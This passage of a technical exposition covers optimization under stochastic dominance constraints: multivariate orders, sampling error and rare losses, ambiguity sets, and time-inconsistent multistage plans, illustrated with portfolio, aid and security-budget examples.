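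$$E[(\eta - X)_+] \le E[(\eta - Y)_+] \;\text{ for } \eta \le r, \qquad E[(X - \eta)_+] \ge E[(Y - \eta)_+] \;\text{ for } \eta \ge r.$$

Below the reference point, this is the familiar limit on expected shortfall. Above it, the average amount by which $X$ exceeds each threshold must be at least as large as for $Y$. In the example with cash and a risky asset, let $r = 1$. The constraints below $r$ again limit the risky share to 0.5. The constraints above $r$ require a share of at least 0.25, because the portfolio's good payoff must reach the benchmark's 1.5. Pure cash satisfied the second-order constraint but fails here because it has no chance of a gain.

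The new inequalities make the computation harder because they generally make the feasible set non-convex. They set a lower bound on the expected excess above a threshold, which is convex in the decision. For example, if the benchmark is either of the two assets that pay 0 or 6 on opposite sides of a coin, and $r = 0$, then each asset alone passes but every mix fails, as under first-order dominance.

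Peng Xu (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Based on Markowitz Stochastic Dominance Criteria*, therefore uses a mixed-integer program with $n^2 + n$ binary variables for $n$ scenarios. Each of the study's windows has 36 monthly returns and so needs 1,332 binary variables, while a year of 250 daily returns would need 62,750. A stricter version also covers investors who overweight small probabilities. It also requires first-order dominance over the middle of the distribution (roughly 64% in this study), which adds another $n^2$ binary variables.

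The study again used data on 49 US industries from 1964 to 2024 and moved the window forward one year at a time. Egozcue and colleagues showed in 2011 that an investor with a single utility function of this shape may put everything into one asset. The portfolios in this study had to satisfy all such investors, and they held between 2 and 13 industries, most often including gold. In every window, some portfolio dominated the market on past data.

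| Portfolio, 1967–2024 | Mean annual return | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz dominance | 12.22% | 18.27% | −26.93% |
| Stricter version | 12.22% | 17.85% | −25.23% |
| Market | 12.32% | 17.62% | −28.54% |

(The portfolios in the table take the risk-free rate as the reference point. Using the market's median return instead changed little.)

The portfolios' higher mean return on past data did not carry over to later years, but their worst outcomes were slightly milder than the market's. The worst 5% of 58 yearly returns is only about three years, so this difference is weak evidence. With three-year windows and one-year holding periods, the mean did not improve, which also fits the suspicion that momentum produced some of the 5.9 points in the earlier study.

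Markowitz dominance gives up the protection against long shots. Suppose the benchmark pays 0 or 6 with equal chance and the reference point is 0. The 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000 now dominates the benchmark, because it has no losses and its average excess is larger at every threshold. A certain payoff of 4 does not dominate the benchmark. If the reference point were 6, the long shot would no longer dominate either, because its expected shortfall below 6 is larger than the benchmark's.

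### S-shaped utilities: risk-seeking in losses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments, describes the opposite pattern, in which people seek risk in losses and avoid it in gains. *Stochastic Dominance Constrained Optimization with S-shaped Utilities* puts this preference into the objective and keeps an ordinary first- or second-order constraint.

Without a constraint, such an investor's problem may have no solution. If the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, losing 100 hurts only ten times as much as losing 1, but accepting the larger loss raises a hundred times as much money to spend on gains elsewhere. The investor would therefore accept ever larger losses in a few bad states of the market. The usual remedy is a hard floor on wealth, which a dominance constraint can replace.

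The paper assumes a complete market, in which an investor can buy any pattern of payoffs across states. In this setting, the first-order constraint is the easier one. The best payoff is always lower in states where a dollar of payoff costs more, so the ranking of its outcomes is known in advance. First-order dominance then requires the payoff in each state to be at least the benchmark's quantile at the same rank. The problem splits into one small maximization per state, and the lack of concavity doesn't make it harder to solve. In the closed-form solution, the investor receives the benchmark's payoff in bad states and an unconstrained investor's payoff in good ones.

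A second-order constraint links the states through their running sums, so the problem can no longer be solved state by state. The usual duality proof also fails because it needs a concave objective. The paper's algorithm finds the states where the unconstrained payoff is below the benchmark's and raises it there as needed, but the algorithm can fail, and its result may be suboptimal.

In a simulated market with one stock, one bond and a 20-year horizon, the investor had a budget of 10. With a benchmark that cost 7.1, the investor's payoff equalled the benchmark's in the worst 39% of market states. With a better benchmark that cost 8.7, the share rose to 71%. In both cases the payoff also dominated the benchmark in the first order, so the algorithm did not use the extra freedom that the second-order constraint allows.

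## Outcomes with several dimensions

So far each outcome has been a single number, such as a portfolio's return. Many decisions affect several things, such as cost, delay and harm, and the benchmark then needs a value for each. Quantities that should be small enter with a minus sign, so larger values are still better. Imposing an ordinary dominance constraint on each dimension, the obvious extension, ignores whether bad outcomes occur together.

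Suppose an aid agency is sending 6 tonnes of food and 6 tonnes of medicine to a town. Under its current split plan, exactly one shipment arrives, with equal chances for each. Under the joint plan, either both arrive or neither does. Food and medicine each arrive half the time under both plans. Each plan therefore dominates the other in each dimension, and separate constraints on food and medicine would let the agency switch to the joint plan. That plan leaves the town with nothing half the time, which never happens under the split plan.

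### Weighted sums and utility functions of the whole vector

The difference appears when we add up the dimensions. With nonnegative weights $c_1$ and $c_2$, the split plan yields $6c_1$ or $6c_2$, and the joint plan yields 0 or $6(c_1 + c_2)$. The two means are equal and the split plan's worse outcome is never lower, so the split plan dominates the joint plan in the second order for all such weights. The joint plan does not dominate the split plan when the weights are equal and positive, because the split plan then always yields the same total.

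Dentcheva and Ruszczyński turned this test into a constraint in *Optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints* (2009). Under linear dominance, a random vector $X$ dominates $Y$ if

$$c^\top X \succeq c^\top Y \qquad \text{for every } c \ge 0,$$

where $c^\top X$ is the weighted sum of the coordinates of $X$ and $\succeq$ is ordinary second-order dominance. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number makes no difference, so it is enough to consider weights that add up to 1.

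*A Cutting Surface Method for Uncertain Linear Programs with Polyhedral Stochastic Dominance* (Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra, 2008) requires dominance only for weights in a chosen polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The full multivariate order is stricter than linear dominance because it requires $E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)]$ for every nondecreasing, concave function $u$ of the whole vector. One such function is the smaller of the two amounts, which describes a town that can use medicine only together with food. Its mean is 0 under the split plan and 3 under the joint plan, so the split plan no longer dominates under this order.

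| Order | What the constraint requires | Split dominates joint | Joint dominates split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate by coordinate | ordinary dominance in each dimension | yes | yes |
| Polyhedral | ordinary dominance for all weights in a chosen set | yes | only if no weights in the set are both positive |
| Linear | ordinary dominance for all nonnegative weights | yes | no |
| Full | higher expected utility for all nondecreasing, concave $u$ | no | no |

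The full order implies linear dominance, which implies dominance in each coordinate and for any smaller set of nonnegative weights. Polyhedral dominance implies dominance in each coordinate if its set of weights includes the vectors that put all the weight on one dimension, as Noyan and Rudolf (2012) point out in *Optimization with multivariate conditional value-at-risk constraints*.

The choice between the linear and full orders depends on whether the dimensions can substitute for each other. If more medicine can make up for less food at some unknown rate, linear dominance covers the possible rates. If the town needs both, only the full order protects it. The same difference appears in the dual, where, according to Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra, the multiplier of a linear dominance constraint is a sum or integral of concave utility functions, each applied to one weighted sum. No function of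 this kind has a higher expected value under the joint plan than under the split plan, so the multiplier cannot be the smaller of the two amounts.

If the coordinates of $X$ are independent of one another, and so are those of $Y$, checking each coordinate is enough for all four orders. This is because we can replace the coordinates of $Y$ with those of $X$ one at a time. The other coordinates are independent of the one being replaced, so averaging utility over them gives a nondecreasing, concave function of that coordinate alone. Ordinary dominance guarantees that the replacement does not lower expected utility.

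Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra also show that dependence between random quantities can tighten the constraints in a small production problem with random resource limits. The first limit is 190 or 210, and the second is 35 or 45. When all the random quantities vary independently, separate constraints on each resource are enough. In another version, the first limit is low exactly when the second is high, so with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 the weighted limit is always about 93.3. Resource use must then stay below a fixed total in every scenario, and the maximum of one test objective falls from 290 to at most 280.

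### What the weights commit a decision to

The set of allowed weights determines which rates of exchange between the dimensions the decision must respect. Suppose the existing plan delivers 3 tonnes of food and 4 of medicine for certain, and each weight must be at least 0.25. Since the weights add up to 1, neither can exceed 0.75, so a tonne of one good counts at most three times as much as a tonne of the other. A new plan that delivers 2 tonnes of food and 8 of medicine passes, because it gains 4 tonnes of medicine for the 1 tonne of food it loses. A new plan that delivers 2 tonnes of food and 6 of medicine fails, because with a weight of 0.75 on food and 0.25 on medicine it scores 3, while the existing plan scores 3.25.

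If the set also includes a weight of 1 on food and 0 on medicine, no amount of medicine can compensate for the lost tonne. Similarly, if extra profit should never offset extra harm, the set must include the weight vector that puts all the weight on harm. Narrower sets permit some exchange, but how much depends on the units. A minimum weight of 0.25 implies a different trade-off if the agency measures medicine in kilograms, whereas the set of all nonnegative weights is the same in any units.

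The weights may come from several people. Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra (2010), in *Sample average approximation of stochastic dominance constrained programs*, suggest asking each decision-maker for a weight vector and requiring dominance for every mixture of these vectors. Checking only the individual vectors would not be enough. If one person cares only about food and another only about medicine, the joint plan satisfies the dominance constraint against the split plan under each person's weights, but not under equal weights.

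When many people supply weights, as in a survey, a few extreme answers can greatly enlarge the set of weight vectors. Hu and colleagues therefore propose using a statistical confidence region for the average weight vector. This region shrinks as more people respond, so it can exclude the weights of a sizeable minority, whom the constraint may then fail to protect.

The dimensions can also be rewards in successive periods, in which case the weights are discount factors. *Stochastic dynamic optimization with multivariate stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2007) requires dominance for every discount sequence in a given family. A solution to this constrained problem also solves a risk-neutral problem with a suitable random discount sequence.

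### Searching for the worst weights

Linear and polyhedral dominance involve infinitely many weight vectors, and passing at several of them proves little about the rest. Suppose the benchmark and a new option deliver these amounts:

| Probability | Benchmark (food, medicine) | New option (food, medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | (9, 9) |
| 0.25 | (6, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0, 6) | (0, 4) |

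The new option dominates if only food counts, if only medicine counts, or if both count equally. It does not dominate at any other pair of weights. With a weight of 1/3 on food and 2/3 on medicine, for example, its lowest weighted sum is 1.33, while the benchmark's is 2.

To find such violations for a given decision $x$, the solver takes each benchmark outcome $y_i$ in turn and looks for the weights in the set $W$ that maximize the excess shortfall:

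$$\max_{c \in W} \; \Big( E[(c^\top y_i - c^\top G(x))_+] - E[(c^\top y_i - c^\top Y)_+] \Big).$$

Both expected shortfalls are convex in $c$, but their difference need not be convex or concave and can have many separate peaks. In the example with $y_i = (2, 2)$, the excess rises to 1/6 when the weight on food is 1/3, falls to zero at 1/2, and rises to 1/6 again at 2/3. A local search may stop at a low peak and miss a higher one. Any violation is enough to reject the current decision, but accepting it requires proof that no peak is above zero.

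Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra proved that with finitely many scenarios, it is enough to check finitely many weight vectors. The weights can be divided into regions within which the same benchmark outcomes have weighted sums below $c^\top y_i$. Inside a region, the benchmark's shortfall is linear in $c$, so the excess is convex and its maximum lies at a corner. The corners are either corners of $W$ or weights at which several benchmark outcomes have equal weighted sums. In the example, the weights on food to check are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and the violation appears at 1/3 and 2/3.

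This list depends only on the benchmark and $W$, so the solver could in principle generate it in advance and solve one linear program. But the list can be extremely long. With four dimensions and 100 benchmark outcomes, about 3.9 million groups of four outcomes might tie, although many of those ties would require negative weights.

Cut generation avoids listing them all. As in the univariate cutting-plane methods, the solver starts with few constraints and adds violated ones until none are violated, but in each round it must now search for both a weight vector and a benchmark outcome at which the current solution's shortfall is too large. The procedure ends because each new weight vector comes from the finite list. Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra search with an integer program in which a binary variable for each scenario indicates whether the decision's weighted sum falls below the threshold.

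This search can take nearly all of the computing time. Noyan and Rudolf measured it for a weaker constraint that compares CVaR at a single level for all weights in a polyhedron. With four criteria, 200 scenarios and a level of 0.05, solving took 5,006 seconds on average over five samples. The four corners of the weight set, included from the start, were sufficient in every sample, so nearly all of that time went to confirming that no other weights were needed.

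### The strictest order is a linear program

Linear constraints can express the full order, even though it involves every concave function of several variables and so looks harder to check. Armbruster and Luedtke (2010) showed this in *Models and Formulations for Multivariate Dominance Constrained Stochastic Programs*. In 2008, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra knew of no simple test for the order. First-order dominance between vectors still requires integer variables.

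The lotteries from Luedtke's univariate program explain why this is possible. Together they must still reproduce the benchmark's distribution, and the only change for vectors is that the limit on each lottery's mean, $\sum_j \pi_{ij}\, y_j \le G_i(x)$, must hold in every coordinate. In the aid example, if the joint plan is the benchmark, the split plan's outcome of 6 tonnes of food and no medicine can be exchanged only for the outcome with nothing, because any chance of the full delivery would raise the lottery's mean amount of medicine above zero. The same is true, with food in place of medicine, when only medicine arrives. Dominance fails because the lotteries never include the full delivery, which the benchmark requires half the time.

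With $N$ scenarios, $M$ benchmark outcomes and $d$ dimensions, the program needs $NM$ extra variables and $N(d+1) + M$ constraints, so each further dimension adds only $N$ constraints. In *Stochastic Programming with Multivariate Second Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, Meskarian, Fliege and Xu (2014) use this program to divide a budget among 50 projects with five objectives. They report average solution times of 0.6 seconds with 100 scenarios and 181.8 seconds with 500. Their own method, which penalizes the largest violation of linear dominance over all weights, took 5.4 and 90.2 seconds. The two methods enforce different constraints, so the times are only roughly comparable.

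The easier program is also useful when only linear dominance is required. Any decision that satisfies the full order also satisfies the linear one, so in a maximization problem its objective value is a lower bound on the best value achievable under linear dominance. Separate constraints on each coordinate give an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, searching for the worst weights may not be worth the time.

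### A security budget for ten urban areas

Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra applied dominance with a set of weights to US homeland-security funding in *Risk Adjusted Budget Allocation Models with Application in Homeland Security* (2010). They divide a fixed budget among ten urban areas. Each area's share of the total risk is uncertain and depends on the criterion, which can be property losses, fatalities, air departures or average daily bridge traffic. For each criterion, the misallocation is the sum of the amounts by which areas' budget shares fall short of their risk shares. The two benchmarks are an allocation based on a RAND Corporation report and the government's average allocation.

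Noyan and Rudolf solved the same problem with 100 scenarios. They required each criterion's weight to be at least 1/6, so no criterion could count more than three times as much as another. They minimized the expected misallocation under the least favourable weights allowed.

| Allocation | New York | Four medium-risk areas | Five lower-risk areas | Expected misallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dominance constraint | 33.1% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 0.316 |
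| Dominance over both benchmarks | 49.1% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 0.339 |
| Government benchmark | 31.9% | 45.4% | 22.7% | 0.346 |
| RAND benchmark | 58.6% | 34.3% | 7.1% | 0.394 |

The constraint moved 16% of the budget to New York and raised the expected misallocation by 7%, but the misallocation stayed below that of both benchmarks. Noyan and Rudolf attribute the shift to the RAND benchmark, which gives New York a large share, and to the volatility of New York's risk. An allocation that gives New York much less than RAND does cannot meet the stricter constraints. In a version with only the RAND benchmark, widening the set of weights moved still more money from the lower-risk areas to New York.

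With two benchmarks, there may be no allocation that dominates both. Noyan and Rudolf therefore allowed every expected shortfall to exceed the benchmark's by up to 0.005, as the original study had done, and found that smaller tolerances usually left no solution. This is equivalent to a tolerance of $0.005/p$ in CVaR at level $p$. For the worst 1% of outcomes, the tolerance is 0.5, more than the expected misallocation of any allocation in the table.

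A CVaR constraint at the 1% level alone left the allocation unchanged. Adding a constraint on the mean raised New York's share to 49.0%, almost exactly its share under full second-order dominance. Comparing means under all the permitted weights therefore produced nearly the whole shift, and the dominance constraint gave almost no protection against the rarest bad outcomes. Noyan and Rudolf suggest applying the same tolerance to CVaR at every level instead, which would keep the limit on those outcomes tight.

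## Constraints estimated from samples or from uncertain models

The budget problem needed a small tolerance because hardly any allocation could dominate both benchmarks. Constraints estimated from data also need one, because sampling error alone can leave no feasible decision. Users work with samples in place of the distributions of $G(x)$ and $Y$, which they rarely know.

Hu and colleagues give an example in which the benchmark pays −1 or 1 with equal chance and a decision $x$ yields $-x^2$ for certain. Only $x = 0$ is feasible, and its payoff of 0 just equals the benchmark's mean. In any odd number of draws from the benchmark, however large, the 1s outnumber the −1s with probability one half. The benchmark's sample mean is then positive, and the sampled problem has no solution because no decision yields more than 0. This cannot happen if the benchmark is the outcome of an existing decision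 and the user evaluates the benchmark and all decisions on the same draws, because the existing decision then matches the benchmark exactly.

### Sample average approximation

The standard method, sample average approximation, draws $N$ scenarios and requires

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[ (\eta - G_i(x))_+ - (\eta - Y_i)_+ \Big] \le \iota$$

for every threshold $\eta$ in a bounded interval, where $\iota > 0$ is the tolerance. If outcomes are linear in the decision, this is again a linear program.

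Hu and colleagues proved how large $N$ must be for the sampled feasible set to be nearly right. Nearly right means that every decision that meets the true constraint with $\varepsilon$ to spare also passes in the sample, and that every decision that passes in the sample violates the true constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. Both hold with probability at least $1 - \beta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{12\sigma^2}{\tau^2} \, \ln \frac{3 + A^n + 2B^{\,n+m+1}}{\beta}.$$

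Here $n$ is the number of decision variables, $m$ is the number of outcome dimensions, $\tau$ is a sufficiently small number below $2\varepsilon$, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among the random quantities in the constraint. Both $A$ and $B$ grow with the ranges of the decisions, thresholds and weights, where each range is measured in steps about the size of the required accuracy.

The three requirements affect the sample size very differently. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so that the first factor is 1,200. Halving $\tau$ at least quadruples the required sample size. Cutting the failure probability $\beta$ from 5% to 0.05% adds only about 5,500 draws. If $B$ is 1,000 and its term is the largest, each additional decision variable adds about 8,300 draws. The proof covers the decisions, thresholds and weights with a grid and bounds the chance of a large error at each grid point.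 The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number.

The theorem also assumes a compact set of decisions, outcomes that don't change too abruptly with the decision, and light tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially with their size. Since its constants are hard to calculate, Hu and colleagues also propose a test on fresh data. The user draws several new groups of samples, finds the decision's largest excess shortfall in each, and accepts the decision if the average of these values, plus a margin for sampling error, is within the tolerance. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the test errs toward rejection.

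### How far an error in the distribution moves the solution

Stability theorems cover any error in the distributions, not only sampling error. For second-order dominance, Dentcheva and Römisch add the transport distance between the true and estimated distributions of the random inputs, such as asset returns, to the largest error in the benchmark's expected shortfall at any threshold. If this sum is small enough, the optimal value changes by at most a constant times the sum. For higher orders, the theorem uses correspondingly higher-order distances.

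The conditions are a convex problem with a compact set of decisions, outcomes that change at most in proportion to the inputs, and uniform dominance on a bounded interval of thresholds. If the objective is nearly flat, the optimal decision can move much further than the optimal value. When the inputs and the benchmark are bounded and the solution is unique, the error in the sampled optimal value is approximately normal and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. If there are several solutions, the error need not be normal, and Dentcheva and Römisch's 2014 slides, *Stability of optimization problems with stochastic dominance constraints*, recommend subsampling instead of the bootstrap for confidence intervals.

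The theorem's uniform dominance condition matters a great deal. In the earlier portfolio problem, the benchmark paid 0.5 or 1.5, the risky asset paid 0 or 3, and the best risky share was 0.5. Suppose the asset also has a one-in-a-million chance of paying −10, taken from the chance of paying 0. The transport distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.00001. But under the full constraint, which the theorem does not cover, the portfolio may never pay less than 0.5, so the best share falls to about 0.045 and the mean drops from 1.25 to 1.02. If the constraint covers only thresholds from 0.6 to 1.5, uniform dominance holds and the theorem applies. The best share then falls only to 0.49999, although that portfolio pays about −4.5 if the asset pays −10.

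Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński prove a similar bound for first-order dominance in *Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*. They measure errors in probabilities, chiefly the probabilities that the benchmark and each decision's outcome reach a given threshold. The benchmark must have a continuous distribution, and the probabilities for the decision's outcome must change smoothly with the decision. At each optimal decision, there must also be some change to the decision that leaves slack in the dominance constraint at every threshold, at least to a first approximation.

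Without these conditions, small errors can have large effects. In the earlier example, asset $A$ pays 6 on heads, asset $B$ pays 8 on tails, and the benchmark pays 0 or 6 with equal odds. Holding only $B$ is best and has a mean of 4. But if heads outnumber tails in the sampled tosses, $B$ falls below 6 slightly more often than the benchmark allows, and the solver returns $A$, whose mean is 3. With an odd number of tosses, this happens half the time, however large the sample.

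### An event that is missing from the sample

Suppose the benchmark pays 0.5 or 1.5, and a new option pays 2 except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000. The option's true mean is just below 1, so it fails to dominate the benchmark. The probability that 100,000 independent samples contain no loss is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905.$$

In about 90% of samples, the option always pays 2 and satisfies even a first-order constraint by a wide margin. It would usually pass on a fresh sample of the same size too. If the loss occurs once in the sample, its estimated probability is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high, and the estimated mean is −8.

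| Samples | Chance that the loss is missing | Highest probability consistent with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

(The last column is a 95% confidence limit, roughly $3/N$.)

This is consistent with the sample-size theorem, which requires more than a billion samples at $\tau = 0.1$ because the option's variance is about a million. But a user who estimates the variance from 100,000 samples will usually get zero and conclude that far fewer samples are enough. Assuming light tails does not help, because every bounded outcome, including this one, satisfies that assumption. Methods that estimate the quantiles of a language model's harm scores from batches of outputs have the same limitation.

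A known limit on the size of the loss helps because it bounds the expected shortfall that the sample could have missed. If 100,000 samples contain no loss, the probability of a loss is at most about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Multiplying this probability by the largest possible loss gives a bound of about 0.03 if the loss cannot exceed 1,000, and about 30 if it can reach 1,000,000. Sampling is adequate when this bound is well within the tolerance. If there is no tolerance, sampling is never adequate, because the benchmark's payoff is never below 0.5 and no finite sample can prove the same of the option.

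One can also fit a curve to the worst observed outcomes and extrapolate. This is reasonable when disasters are larger versions of ordinary losses, as with floods. It fails when disasters have a separate cause. For example, a curve fitted to 100,000 payoffs of exactly 2 cannot predict the loss.

Missing a rare prize in the sample has the opposite effect, making an option look worse than it is, so the option may fail the constraint when it should pass. The objective is more sensitive to rare prizes, since a one-in-a-million prize that appears once in 100,000 samples contributes ten times too much to the estimated mean.

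### Dominance under every distribution in a set

Instead of relying on one estimated distribution, the user can require dominance under every distribution in a set $\mathcal{Q}$, called an ambiguity set. Dentcheva and Ruszczynski (2010), in *Robust stochastic dominance and its application to risk-averse optimization*, introduced this requirement and derived its optimality conditions. For second-order dominance it reads

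$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{Q}} E_P\big[(\eta - G(x))_+ - (\eta - Y)_+\big] \le 0 \qquad \text{for every } \eta.$$

The same distribution $P$ applies to the decision and the benchmark, so an existing decision used as the benchmark remains feasible.

If $\mathcal{Q}$ consists of a few models, such as three experts' forecasts, the user can impose one ordinary dominance constraint for each. Dominance then also holds under every mixture of the models, because each expected shortfall is linear in the probabilities. The program's size grows in proportion to the number of models.

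A moment set contains every distribution whose mean, variance or similar quantities have given values or fall within given ranges. Guo, Xu and Zhang solved the resulting dominance problems approximately by discretizing the set. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that lower-order moments do not determine a distribution, so the solution can remain too cautious even when the user knows those moments exactly.

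A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a transport distance $\epsilon$ of the sample. With enough data, the ball can shrink toward the true distribution. Mei, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Distributionally robust second-order stochastic dominance constrained optimization with Wasserstein distance*, start from a known duality result. Let $h(\xi)$ be the decision's shortfall minus the benchmark's in scenario $\xi$, at some threshold. The largest mean of $h$ over the ball equals

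$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\epsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \sup_{\xi \in \Xi} \big[ h(\xi) - \lambda \|\xi - \xi_i\| \big] \Big\},$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of possible scenarios and $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ are the sampled ones. The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price on moving probability. Each sampled scenario moves to wherever the excess shortfall, minus the cost of the move, is largest. The formula replaces infinitely many distributions with one variable and $N$ searches, but the searches are hard because $h$ is a difference of two convex functions.

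Mei and colleagues bound the solution from both sides. Their optimistic version uses only $N'$ candidate scenarios and $M$ thresholds, which gives a linear program with $M + NN'M + N'M$ constraints. When $N = N' = M = 100$, that is 1,010,100 constraints, compared with 10,100 for the ordinary constraint in shortfall form. Their cautious version divides the thresholds into intervals and, within each interval, allows a different threshold for every scenario. Any decision that is feasible in this version also satisfies the original constraint, but their program for it is not convex, so they solve a sequence of convex approximations. The convergence theorem for the optimistic version assumes strict feasibility at every threshold, so applying it requires, as before, dropping the lowest thresholds or adding a tolerance.

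Peng and Delage (2024), in *Data-Driven Optimization with Distributionally Robust Second Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, developed the first exact algorithm for the Wasserstein version. *Distributionally robust portfolio optimization with second-order stochastic dominance based on wasserstein metric* combines the Wasserstein ball with moment conditions and obtains semidefinite and second-order cone programs, which are convex but usually harder to solve than linear programs. *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (2026) addresses problem size for sampled Wasserstein constraints in general. It replaces many of the linear constraints with multipliers, so updating the probabilities only requires projecting onto the set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

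The ball also requires far more data in high dimensions. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) studies a different optimization problem, but in the guarantee it uses, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/\max\{2,m\}}$, where $m$ is now the number of random inputs. Halving the radius takes 4 times as many samples with two inputs and 1,024 times as many with ten. Sample average approximation avoids this growth because only the averages in the constraint have to be accurate, whereas the ball has to contain the whole joint distribution.

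### Which rare events an ambiguity set covers

Some ambiguity sets allow only changes to the probabilities of sampled scenarios. If all 100,000 sampled payoffs are 2, for example, no reweighting can produce a loss. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses two sets of this kind and a Wasserstein ball, which also includes outcomes that never occurred in the sample. Peng Xu's portfolio test also only reweighted the sample, by shifting probability toward single past days.

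Moment sets can include distributions with large losses that don't appear in the sample. For example, a distribution with a known mean and standard deviation can still have a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome 1,000 standard deviations below the mean. But if all the other outcomes are equal, a sample without the loss gives an estimated standard deviation of zero, and a moment set built from that estimate gives no protection against the loss.

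A Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ includes any distribution made by moving a probability $p$ of the estimated distribution by a distance $d$, as long as $pd \le \epsilon$. Including a one-in-a-million loss of 1,000,000 takes a radius of about 1. A ball that large also includes distributions in which every payoff is 1 lower, so the radius can't allow for a tiny chance of ruin without also allowing for a moderate error in ordinary payoffs. If the benchmark's distribution is known, the constraint rejects every option whose estimated mean is less than 1 above the benchmark's.

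With no tolerance, even a very small ball can make the constraint too strict. Suppose that in some possible scenario the new decision yields less than the benchmark does there, and less than the benchmark ever did in the sample. At a threshold just above the decision's payoff, the decision has a shortfall in that scenario, while the benchmark has none there or in the sample. Moving even a little probability to that scenario therefore violates the constraint. Whether the decision passes then depends on which scenarios the user includes in $\Xi$, a choice that the sample and the radius do not determine.

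Peng and Delage found that, with a suitably adjusted radius, their method achieved acceptable out-of-sample feasibility on resource-allocation problems and performed better than the reference strategy. These tests provide good evidence about outcomes common enough to appear in the test data, but they would almost never include a one-in-a-million event.

The remaining option is to add the rare event by hand. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026), which minimizes worst-case disutility without a dominance constraint, mixes a normal market regime with a second one. It counts three crashes in 40 years (2002, 2008 and 2020) and suggests giving the second regime a weight of $3/40 = 0.075$. Even this rate is very uncertain. If the years were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 20%. For a disaster that has never happened, there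 is no count to use, so the user has to supply both its size and its probability.

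## Constraints over several stages: when the first plan is later abandoned

In the problems so far, the decision-maker chooses once. An agent that acts in several stages can solve its problem again after each stage. Under a dominance constraint, it may then abandon the plan it rated best at the start, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

A plan is time consistent if the agent still chooses it when solving the problem again later. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) describes this re-solving as formulating a new problem at each stage that covers only the remaining stages. *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão) interprets consistency to mean that the agent will carry out the planned decisions. Under either description, whether a plan is time consistent depends on the criterion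 the agent uses later.

### A plan that passes at the start and fails halfway

Suppose an agent receives 10 with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses between 6.5 for certain and a gamble that pays 0 or 14 with equal probability. The agent maximizes its mean payoff, subject to SSD over a benchmark that pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 8 with probability 3/4. The constraint needs checking only at the benchmark's values, 0 and 8. It always holds at 0 because no payoff is negative, so only the check at 8 matters.

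| | Mean at the start | Shortfall below 8 at the start | Mean at the choice point | Shortfall below 8 at the choice point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Gamble | 8.5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 6.5 for certain | 8.25 | 0.75 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

At the start, the plan to gamble ends with 0 a quarter of the time, so its expected shortfall is 8/4 = 2. This equals the benchmark's expected shortfall, and the plan has the higher mean, so the agent adopts it. At the choice point, the gamble pays 0 half the time, so its expected shortfall is 8/2 = 4. The gamble now fails the same constraint, while the 6.5 passes, so an agent that solves the problem again takes the 6.5.

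The constraint allows an average shortfall of 2. The branch that yields 10 has no shortfall, so the other branch, which occurs half the time, can have a shortfall of 4. Once the agent reaches the choice point, the 10 is no longer possible, and the constraint reapplied there allows a shortfall of only 2.

This is the inconsistency between options $A$ and $B$ from the section on implied utility functions, now occurring over several stages. Mixing both options with the same third outcome changed which of them passed, and here the third outcome is the 10. An agent that maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function of its total payoff does not have this problem. An agent whose benchmark is a fixed amount also avoids it, because its outcome must reach that amount in every scenario, which leaves no allowance to shift between branches.

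### What the change of plan costs

Switching to 6.5 lowers the mean by 0.25, but the resulting outcome, 10 or 6.5, still satisfies the original constraint. In general, the expected shortfall at the start is the average of the expected shortfalls in the branches, so an outcome that dominates the benchmark in every branch also dominates it at the start. Solving again with the same benchmark therefore makes the agent more cautious than the original constraint requires, as long as every branch has an option that satisfies the constraint.

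The loss can be larger if the agent also makes a decision at the start. Suppose it can take 8.4 for certain instead of entering the lottery.

| Agent | Choice at the start | Choice later | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to its first plan | lottery | gamble | 8.5 |
| Solves again without foreseeing the change | lottery | 6.5 | 8.25 |
| Foresees the change | 8.4 for certain | none | 8.4 |

The second agent rejects a certain 8.4 and ends up with either 10 or 6.5. Every risk-averse person would weakly prefer the 8.4, since it has a higher mean and no risk. The agent rejected it because of a different gamble, which it was never going to take.

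### Keeping the first plan

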